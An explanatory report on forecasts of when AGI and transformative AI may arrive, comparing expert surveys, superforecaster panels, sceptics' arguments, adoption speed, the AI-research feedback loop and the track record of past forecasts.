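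The institute misworded an earlier result. In 2025 it asked panellists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" scenario of AI progress. The rapid scenario came closest to the claims of AI company leaders who expected human-level AI or better between 2026 and 2029. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid and 28% to choose slow. Murphy and colleagues first presented the 23% as the chance of rapid progress, but it is a forecast of how many panellists would choose that scenario. Someone certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out.

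People who expect early arrival reply that the panel has underestimated progress even a few months ahead. In the spring survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. The experts' median forecast for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, was 75% by 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd, who sits on the panel, admits that he underestimated progress too.

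These misses are stronger evidence against the panel's near-term dates than against its 2050 date for AGI. The median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expects this by 2028. Both expect AGI about two decades later. If that gap is right and the software milestone comes two or three years early, AGI will also come two or three years early. The length of the gap depends on how much more an AI needs to do every office job well than to do well on software tests.

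### What the sceptics think is missing

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks large language models are the wrong kind of system for human-level intelligence. They learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, which he argues does not give them a good enough model of the physical world to predict the effects of an action.

LeCun has also argued mathematically that longer answers are less likely to be right. If each step has a small chance *e* of going wrong, and wrong steps can't be corrected, an answer of *n* steps is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At one error per thousand steps, a thousand-step answer is right 37% of the time, and a 5,000-step answer less than 1% of the time.

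But AI agents can often correct wrong steps because they test their work. Even without corrections, the formula puts no fixed limit on the length of an answer. The chance of success falls to 50% at about 0.69/*e* steps, so halving *e*, the error rate per step, doubles the length of answer a model can get right half the time. LeCun's point about the physical world is harder to answer, but it matters less for office work, the only work LEAP's definition of AGI covers.

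Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argues that neural networks do well on problems close to their training data and become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. He does not think larger models will fix this, and he favours combining neural networks with explicit symbolic rules. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported that he dismissed the *AI 2027* scenario as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo".

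Recent results in mathematics are evidence against this argument. In July 2025, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt forecast great advances in AI mathematics, which Todd recalls Marcus calling "pure fantasy". In September 2026, AI apparently solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions, though formal validation could take years. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. No model could have copied those solutions from its training data. However, a proof can be checked, which is an advantage most work lacks. Marcus's doubts are more plausible for work such as choosing a business strategy, where nobody finds out for years whether the answer was right.

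Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. One of his reasons was that AI agents do not learn on the job. A new employee improves over months, while a model starts each task with only its training and whatever notes its user supplies. He also drew on his experience with self-driving cars, where each further "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, took about as much work as the one before. The same difficulty explains why the tasks a model can complete 99% of the time are so much shorter than those it can complete 50% of the time. Karpathy's sceptical forecast of around 2035 matched the late end of the range that Hassabis, who heads an AI laboratory, gave that year.

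People who expect early dates can accept much of this. Today's methods don't have to be sufficient if automated researchers can soon discover better ones, such as a way for models to keep learning after training. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic gives this reply some support. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress over the next 12 months. METR also said that it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the evaluation. Twelve months without an obstacle would also be consistent with Karpathy's forecast of ten years of steady progress.

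### Fast invention and slow adoption

Another argument for later dates is that better AI changes the economy only slowly. Arvind Narayanan, who also co-wrote the LEAP paper, and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. A new method affects the economy only after someone builds it into a product, people learn to use it, and organisations rearrange their work around it. Each stage takes time, and better models do little to speed up the later ones, which depend on training, contracts, law and habit.

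Electricity is one of their precedents for slow adoption. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building to suit the flow of work. In fields such as medicine, where mistakes can be deadly, regulation and professional caution slow adoption further.

On this view, a person can expect AGI early and transformative AI late. If AI that could do most office work appeared in 2029, and firms took 20 years to reorganise around it, the transformation would come in about 2049. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist quoted in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, similarly points to the enormous inertia of the real world. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) estimates that institutions would need more than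 a decade to absorb existing AI even if all progress stopped today.

*Observer* also gives an example of how much a chatbot's results depend on the setting. Walmart's trial of OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which let people buy through ChatGPT, had disappointing results. Walmart then did better with Sparky, a chatbot inside its own app, which about half of the app's users have tried. Sparky's users place orders 35% larger on average, although they may already have been bigger spenders.

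The use of generative AI at work across the US economy has grown fast from a low base. Murphy and colleagues put the share of work hours it assisted at 4.1% in November 2024, and their median expert expected 18% by 2030. Todd gives 5.7% for the end of 2025, above the 4% that most forecasters had expected. If the share keeps growing by about 36% a year, it will reach 26% at the end of 2030 and half of all work hours in early 2033. If it instead grows by about 1.5 percentage points a year, it will reach 13% at the end of 2030 and half in about 2055. The first pattern fits the early forecasts and the second fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but two data points are too few to tell which is right. The 4.1% is also only the midpoint of an estimate that ran from 1.6% to 6.6%.

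Spending on AI has grown faster than forecasters expected. According to Todd, superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd concedes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters predicted. The early decades of electricity might also have combined heavy investment and eager customers with little change in national output.

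Many forecasters expect modest economic effects even if AI improves quickly. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 survey, led by Ezra Karger, that asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public about three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid-progress scenario, only people in the AI industry expected economic growth above 4% a year. At 4% growth, an economy doubles in about 18 years, which is fast for a rich country but too slow to amount to upheaval by 2030. Klement suspects that the industry's higher forecasts partly reflect self-interest.

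An organisation can speed up much less than its individual staff do, even at Anthropic, where staff use AI heavily. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, employees with access to the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence and estimated that the company's progress had only about doubled in speed. Even if the staff's figure is several times too high, the company's gain is still much smaller than theirs. One likely reason is that researchers still have to wait for computing power and for experiments to finish.

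Lifland and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same report. They point out that speeding up a company's overall progress by a factor of 1.7, their estimate of AI's contribution, is a much bigger achievement than making its staff 1.7 times as productive. An AI company can also automate its own research before hospitals or banks adopt its products. The technology could then advance a long way while most of the economy carried on as before.

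Most people might not notice this. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) cites a report that better models no longer matter much to the average ChatGPT user, because earlier ones already answered everyday questions well enough. The big advances that year were in coding agents, which most people, including most journalists and policymakers, never use. So AI can look like a normal technology to them whether or not it is one.

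This reply shows that AI capability could advance quickly without wide adoption, but not that the economy would then transform quickly. Forecasters who expect an early transformation must also assume that AI would speed up its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, an AI that was better than people at nearly all office work could redesign a firm's procedures, train its staff or run a new company that competed with existing ones. It would still face licensing rules, construction times and customers who prefer a human. Slow adoption would also do more to protect jobs than to prevent a catastrophe, because a dangerous system in a laboratory could cause harm before the rest of the economy adopted it.

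### Why one person's forecast should span decades

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should spread their probability for the arrival of transformative AI over a wide range of years, because the evidence cannot narrow the date much further. He thinks the debate between short and long timelines is a mistake.

His first reason is the lasting disagreement among well-informed people. Someone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that most of the experts who disagree with her are wrong, although they may know things she doesn't. Suppose she finds two forecasters equally credible, and one gives transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 while the other gives it 10%. Her own estimate should be about 45%, and most of the remaining 55% should go to the later decades that the second forecaster favours.

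Ord's second reason is that the experts' forecasts are already wide. When Ord wrote the essay, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest 10% of his probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He gave a 28% chance that such AI would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later ones.

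The LEAP results support the same conclusion. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. About half of the spread would therefore have remained even if every expert had adopted the group's central forecast. People who give similar numbers can also have very different reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panellists attributed the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues without more staff.

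Ord's median forecast is 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He could truthfully tell one audience that AI might transform the world within a few years, and another that it will more likely take 10 or 20. He thinks some of the public disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar forecasts.

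The AI Futures Project's revisions are a good argument for wide ranges. The group's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. *The Independent* reported that the new date for superintelligence was 2034. By November 2026 the group had returned to very early dates, so anyone who had treated the December forecast as settled would have had to redo their plans.

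Someone who expects early dates can reply that forecasts should change with new evidence. Ord wrote before METR's November report, and LEAP collected its dates in the spring. An expert who has not considered later evidence deserves less weight than one who has. Zvi goes further and thinks people should have shortened their timelines months before the report, because AI companies had described how fast they were moving.

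But METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index behind its estimate measures easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025, the baseline, might have been unusually slow. METR also noted that further automation of research could make its estimate too low. All this is reason to give the next few years more probability than Ord did, but not to rule out later decades.

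### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Ord warns against two ways of misusing a wide range of dates. One is to pick whichever plausible date is most convenient. He compares people who do this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts also consider it credible that there will be no eruption. The other is to wait until the date becomes clear, when only crude emergency measures may be left.

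He recommends putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because that is when the world would be least prepared. He thinks governments, academics and civil society put too little effort into this. People who already work on AI risk may focus on it too much and neglect projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field or completing a PhD.

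If transformative AI arrives late, it also calls for different plans. Ord points out that by 2035 other companies might lead the industry, China might make its own advanced chips, and unemployment might have changed what voters want from AI regulation. A plan built around today's companies and politicians could be useless by then. Campaigners who had predicted an early catastrophe might also have lost the public's trust.

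Zvi, who expects much earlier dates than Ord, agrees that preparations have to cover both early and late dates. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 date would leave, or if it assumes that the decisive events happen in 2027 and has no fallback.

How much effort should go to slow projects depends on how likely transformative AI is to arrive early. Ord gives the example of a book that would take about five years to be written, published and widely read, and assumes a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives in that time. If its arrival would make the book worthless, the book's expected value falls by 20%. The book is still a better choice than a quick project if its benefit would otherwise be more than 1.25 times as large. Someone who puts the chance of arrival within five years at 80% would need a benefit more than five times as large. Ord adds that quick projects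 also gain because fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, so each person's work has more effect. He still guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time.

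## Why the timeline forecasts differ and how past ones have fared

A forecast of 2028 and one of 2050 can differ partly because the forecasters are predicting different events, or because they answered questions whose wording pushes people towards different years. Most of the remaining gap comes from disagreement about how much AI will speed up AI research. The accuracy of earlier forecasts gives some guidance on whom to believe, but few of the forecasts that can now be checked were about anything as large as AGI.

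### What each forecaster is waiting for

The table compares six events whose forecast dates are widely quoted. Two come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts and build a scored record. Two more come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016.

| Event | What AI has to do | Physical work? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | Write code so well that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than the AI | No |
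| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | As one system, pass a chat-based Turing test, a test of ambiguous sentences and a school-leaver's maths exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | No |
| General AI (Metaculus) | As one system, pass a two-hour Turing test, a broad academic exam and a set of programming problems, and assemble a model car from instructions | A little |
| AGI (LEAP) | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | No |
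| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |

Metaculus uses specific tests so that people can agree on whether the event has happened, so its dates may be a poor guide to AI's economic effects. A system could pass an exam and build a model car without being able to hold down a job. Another could do most office work before anyone had tested it on a video game from 1984.

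A forecaster can give very different dates for these events without contradicting herself. She might expect an automated coder in 2028 and AGI, as LEAP defines it, in 2035. If she also thought robots would lag 15 years behind office software, she would expect high-level machine intelligence in 2050. A newspaper could report any of these dates as her forecast for "human-level AI".

Under a loose enough definition, AGI already exists. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought such a system already exists, 24.3% expected one within two years, and 19.4% expected one in three to five years. In total, 66% thought AGI exists or will exist within five years. Yet 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental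 breakthrough, so at least 18% must have held both views. Some of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon, and others may have had different ideas of AGI in mind when answering the two questions. A survey of 103 people is too small to settle much, but it shows how much the term "AGI" leaves undefined.

### Every task in 2047, every occupation in 2116

A precise definition does not remove the problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, which 2,778 researchers answered. Some participants estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to ignore aspects of work where being human is an advantage in itself, such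 as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

The combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (the version about tasks) by 2047 and of full automation of labour (the version about occupations) by 2116.

These dates are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore arrive by the time high-level machine intelligence does, or very soon after, but the surveyed researchers put it 69 years later. The gap can't be explained by sceptics happening to get the question about occupations, because Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random and had 1,714 usable answers to one and 774 to the other.

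The gap between the forecasts for every task and for full automation has appeared in all four surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the first survey the forecasts, counted from 2016, were 45 years for every task and 122 years for full automation. The latest figures come from a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

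| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who were asked about occupations first had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Working through concrete cases may have made full automation seem more distant. Some people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Some may also have thought about when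 employers would actually replace people, despite being instructed not to.

When the researchers named the jobs they expected to be automated last, the largest group of answers (91) fell under computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Three years later, programming and mathematics are the fields in which AI has advanced most, which casts doubt on those answers. Perhaps the researchers overrated the difficulties of their own work because they knew them best, in which case their forecast of 2116 is too late. But the idea that a job is more than a list of separate tasks also matches the experience of firms that have tried to automate one.

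News reports usually quote the earlier date, so someone who reads that AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2042 may not learn that the same survey can also support 2098. *2022 AI expert survey results*, which announced the previous round, admitted that its headline figure was biased because it left out the answers on full automation.

### The form of the question

Whether a question fixes the probability or the number of years also moves the forecast date by many years. For every question about timing, half the participants received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half received fixed numbers of years (10, 20, and 40 or 50) and estimated the probability for each. In principle, both forms draw out the same belief. Someone who answers "20 years" for a 50% chance in the first form should answer "50%" for 20 years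 in the second.

People who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities gave much later forecasts than people who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years. In 2023, the first group's combined answers reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2057, and the second group's reached it by 2040. Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which gives 2047, a year that neither group's answers produced.

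The two forms of the question gave dates 17 years apart, a larger gap than the 13 years by which the headline date moved between 2022 and 2023. That move is still informative, because the surveys used the same mixture of forms each time. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) confirms that almost all the questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Even the form that gave the later date in 2023 put it earlier than the combined forecast had in 2022. So the survey is a better guide to how researchers' opinions are changing than to the date itself.

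The group's date also depends on how the survey team combines the answers. They fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers to estimate that person's chance of arrival by every future year, then average the curves. The 50% date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, which may differ from the date the middle respondent gave. Suppose 30% of researchers think an event will practically never happen. The average can reach 50% only when the other 70% put the chance at about 71% on average, since 0.7 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. A skeptical minority can therefore delay the group's date by decades. The effect would be largest for an event that sounds extreme, such as the automation of every job.

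Individual researchers' forecasts differ greatly, though the researchers seem not to realise how much. Only 10% said they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the timing of high-level machine intelligence.

### Who answered

The 2023 survey went to every researcher with a findable email address who had published the year before at one of six leading conferences and journals. It drew responses from 15% of the 18,459 working addresses. The survey offered participants $50 and described its topic only vaguely in the invitation, so that replies would not come mainly from people with strong views. Portfolio reports a lower response rate in December 2024, about 10%, with 2,052 answers from 19,874 addresses. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 answers.

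A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards alarm, but that criticism was mainly about the answers on extinction. One known imbalance in the sample made the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence slightly later. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else, but they were only 84% as likely as average to respond, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

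Other biases are harder to measure. Staff at the leading AI companies tend to expect early dates, but they publish less than they used to, so a survey that finds people through publications probably reaches too few of them. On the other hand, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that people who chose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about what the field can achieve.

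A plainer weakness of the latest results is that they were 21 months old when they came out. The researchers answered before METR had published its first time horizons and before coding agents were in wide use, so the 2042 date reflects their views at the end of 2024. The survey's lead author writes in the FAQ that people should treat such forecasts as rough estimates and should often respond to them with more careful analysis rather than act on the exact figures.

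### Whether AI research feeds on itself

People who agree on what event they are forecasting and on the evidence so far can still give dates decades apart because they disagree about what happens once AI does much of the work of AI research. The argument for an early date relies on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and the research produces better AI.

Such a loop does not have to accelerate, because each improvement also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next may take more work. Whether it accelerates depends on whether the extra research effort grows faster than the difficulty. If AI becomes twice as good at research in the next 12 months, by whatever measure, the doublings after that could go in three ways.

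| Each further doubling takes | Time for two doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less time than the last | 21.6 months | 4.5 years |
| The same time | 24 months | 10 years |
| 25% more time than the last | 27 months | 33 years |

The three cases are about five months apart after two doublings, which is well within the error of any existing measurement, but almost three decades apart after ten. So two careful people can look at the same two years of data and reach dates as different as those of the AI Futures Project and LEAP.

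AI researchers are divided on the loop. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts surveyed them on the argument that automated research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Each time, the median answer was that the argument had about an even chance (41% to 60%) of being broadly correct. Yet the median participant gave only a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within 30 years. These answers barely changed between 2016 and 2023, while the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 14 years earlier. News about AI's abilities has therefore changed researchers' views on when the loop could start, but not on how strong it would be.

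For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and AI companies in August and September 2025. Most expected AI to progress from assisting with AI development to doing it independently, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about what would follow, with university researchers more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The companies' researchers may have better evidence or a stronger interest in rapid progress, and we cannot tell from interviews which explains the difference.

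The main reason for doubt is that researchers must wait for computing power and for experiments to finish. Anthropic's staff estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, but Lifland and colleagues estimate that it makes the company's overall progress only 1.7 times as fast. Suppose a share *s* of the original work does not speed up at all and the rest goes 12 times as fast. The work then takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/12 of the original time. Setting this equal to 1/1.7 gives *s* ≈ 0.55, so more than half of the work would be no faster with AI. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the company would progress only 1/0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast as without AI.

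Both inputs are uncertain, and the staff's figure is probably too high. If the true figure is 3, the unaccelerated share is about 38% and the ceiling rises to about 2.6. Either way, people who expect explosive progress have to believe that AI will shrink the unaccelerated share too, for instance by choosing experiments better or learning more from small ones. Human researchers already do this when computing power is scarce, and automated ones might be much better at it.

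In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked participants how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of various inputs. Participants thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI progress the most, and halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms the least. If that is right, adding many automated researchers would help less than the loop implies, because they would add effort but no chips. But so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

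Direct evidence about the loop is recent and mixed. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is the best sign so far that the loop has begun. Naam's finding that OpenAI's agents are improving more slowly on real research tasks than METR's chart predicts is evidence against this. Both can be true, because an acceleration from a low level could show up first in a company's overall output. But a single doubling in speed is consistent with all three rows of the table above.

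### How earlier forecasts turned out

The best-known failed forecasts set dates that were too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), and more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to be exciting but far enough away that nobody will hold them to it.

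In the large surveys, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence stayed near 2060 from 2016 to 2022 and then moved closer. It was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 at the end of 2024. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from late 2019 that gave 2060, in line with the rounds before and after it. If forecasters always answered "about 20 years", the date would instead get a year later every year. A sceptic could reply that the latest answer, 18 years, is within the range Armstrong and Sotala found forecasters favour, as is LEAP's 2050 seen from 2026.

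Three revisions in a row towards earlier dates suggest that the researchers had been too slow to respond to evidence. A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier next time should move it now, so a good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict. The three revisions could still be luck, because if each were equally likely to go either way, all three would move earlier one time in eight.

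In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast put general AI about half a century away. By the end of 2024 the median had fallen to about 2031, but over 2025 it moved later again, to about 2033. That shift was small compared with the earlier fall, but it came in a year of strong results for AI, when forecasters who merely followed the headlines would have kept moving their date earlier. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks such revisions by Metaculus and more than a dozen named researchers from 2023 to 2026, so readers can judge how forecasters change their views long before anyone can judge whether they were right.

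Forecasts of specific achievements are easier to check, and the recent ones have mostly been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and in September 2025 it scored the questions whose deadlines had passed. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Result by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
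|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad academic exam | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One such result would prove little, since an event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 times, but four look like a shared mistake about the pace of AI. The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions. Across all the tournament's questions, however, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. A superforecaster's general record therefore does not make her better than a specialist at forecasting AI.

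One forecast in the 2023 AI Impacts survey may prove a larger miss. Participants gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems within 27 years, or by about 2050. If the proof announced in September 2026 holds up, AI did so in three years. Participants put writing a good machine-learning paper 19 years away and wiring a new house 17 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in LEAP's 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance of a Millennium Prize solution by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. Mathematics is the strongest example for the view that researchers are too cautious, and wiring a house may take longer than the 17 years forecast.

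The forecasters with the earliest dates have erred in the other direction. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred on its quantitative measures, which advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, according to a self-assessment in February 2026. Most of its other predictions were on schedule. At that pace, an event it placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would take about 37 months and arrive in May 2028. That is a modest error for a scenario that many readers took for science fiction. But the forecasters graded themselves on measures they had chosen, and the assessment covers only the opening months, before AI transforms research in the scenario.

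In the mid-2020s, AI progressed faster than most experts and superforecasters expected, but more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted.

### Good records on near questions

Accuracy on near-term questions is only weak evidence that a forecaster will be right about AGI. A forecaster who answers a hundred questions about next year's test scores soon learns whether she tends to go too high or too low. AGI will arrive once or not at all, so she will find out how well she judged it too late to use what she learns. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the same point about experts, who know AI systems well but cannot have a record on AGI itself.

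Forecasting test scores and forecasting AGI also call for different judgements. Extending a trend is often enough to predict a test score a year ahead. A date for AGI depends on whether the trend continues for another decade, how test scores relate to real jobs, and whether AI speeds up AI research. Someone could therefore be excellent at predicting test scores but poor at judging when AGI will arrive. Simon was broadly right that computers would learn to play excellent chess and prove theorems, but he was wrong by decades about when they could do human work in general.

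The AI Impacts surveys show how loosely people connect forecasts for specific tasks with forecasts for AI as a whole. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. The date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Near dates have less room to move, but that cannot explain why a third of the individual tasks moved later while the date for automating all tasks moved much earlier. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, the researchers seem to have changed their general impression of AI more than they changed any estimate that could support a date for AGI.

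Short-range forecasting records can still rule out some theories. Theories that imply slow progress in software and mathematics have lost credibility since 2022, so anyone who expects transformative AI to arrive late for that reason has reason to reconsider. Others expect it late because they doubt that success in software will carry over to the rest of the economy, and that doubt has not yet been tested in a comparable way.

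### What could narrow the disagreement by 2028

The early forecasts are specific enough to be proved wrong soon. Lifland and colleagues think an automated researcher better than the best human teams will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Suppose someone gives equal odds to an early view, which puts the chance of such a system existing by the end of 2028 at 80%, and a late view, which puts it at 15%. If the system exists by then, her confidence in the early view should rise from 50% to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.15), or 84%. If it doesn't, and nobody has paused the most advanced work, her confidence should fall to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.85), or 19%.

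The length of the real research tasks that agents complete inside AI companies is a better measure of progress than another test score. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's agents managed 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If we start from six hours in October 2026 and hold the success rate at 35%, a doubling every four months would bring the length to about 540 hours by December 2028, which is more than three months of full-time work. A doubling every seven months would bring it to about 80 hours, and a doubling every year to 27 hours. These outcomes differ enough to be told apart even with considerable measurement error, provided that the company reports how the mix of tasks has changed.

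The pace of progress within a company would test the loop itself. METR now estimates Anthropic's speed-up at about twofold. If it reached fivefold or more in 2028 without faster growth in computing power, AI would have begun to overcome the delays of testing and experiment. If it were still near twofold while AI did nearly all the coding, people who expect those delays to hold research back would have a much stronger case.

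The share of work hours that generative AI assists is one of the most closely watched numbers, but it probably won't settle the dispute over fast and slow adoption by the end of 2028. It will be about 14% by then if it keeps growing at its recent percentage rate, and about 10% if it grows by the same number of percentage points each year. Earlier estimates of this share had a margin of error wider than that difference. Evidence from work outside software may come sooner. If an AI system outperformed experienced professionals in a field with little public data and no automatic way to check the result, such as negotiating contracts or managing a building project, that would be strong evidence against the view that AI's success in code and mathematics is a special case.

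## Where the probabilities of catastrophe come from

Every published percentage for the chance of an AI catastrophe starts with someone's judgement. Some figures come from surveys of AI researchers, and others from forecasters who debated for weeks. A few analysts split the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply them, while some well-known people simply state a number. The results range from about 0.1% to near certainty. Part of that range exists because the estimates cover different outcomes and deadlines, and much of the rest depends on who answered.

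### What AI researchers answered

When journalists write that AI researchers put the risk at 5% or 10%, the figure usually comes from a survey by AI Impacts. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked participants for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They gave each participant one of three versions of the question, chosen at random.

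| Cause and deadline in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

These answers are inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more likely than all kinds combined. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. Perhaps extinction seemed more plausible to the researchers when the question included a specific cause. The 100-year deadline lowered the mean by less than two percentage points, so either the researchers expected nearly all the danger to fall within a century or they paid little attention to the deadline.

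Almost all participants also answered a broader question, in which they had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and divide 100% among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad" was only 9%, little more than half the 16.2% for the general question, and the median was again 5%. The mean was lower even though "extremely bad", with extinction given as an example, covered at least as much as the other questions did, and even though assuming that the technology exists should raise the estimate. Perhaps people who have to divide 100% among several outcomes leave less for any one of them.

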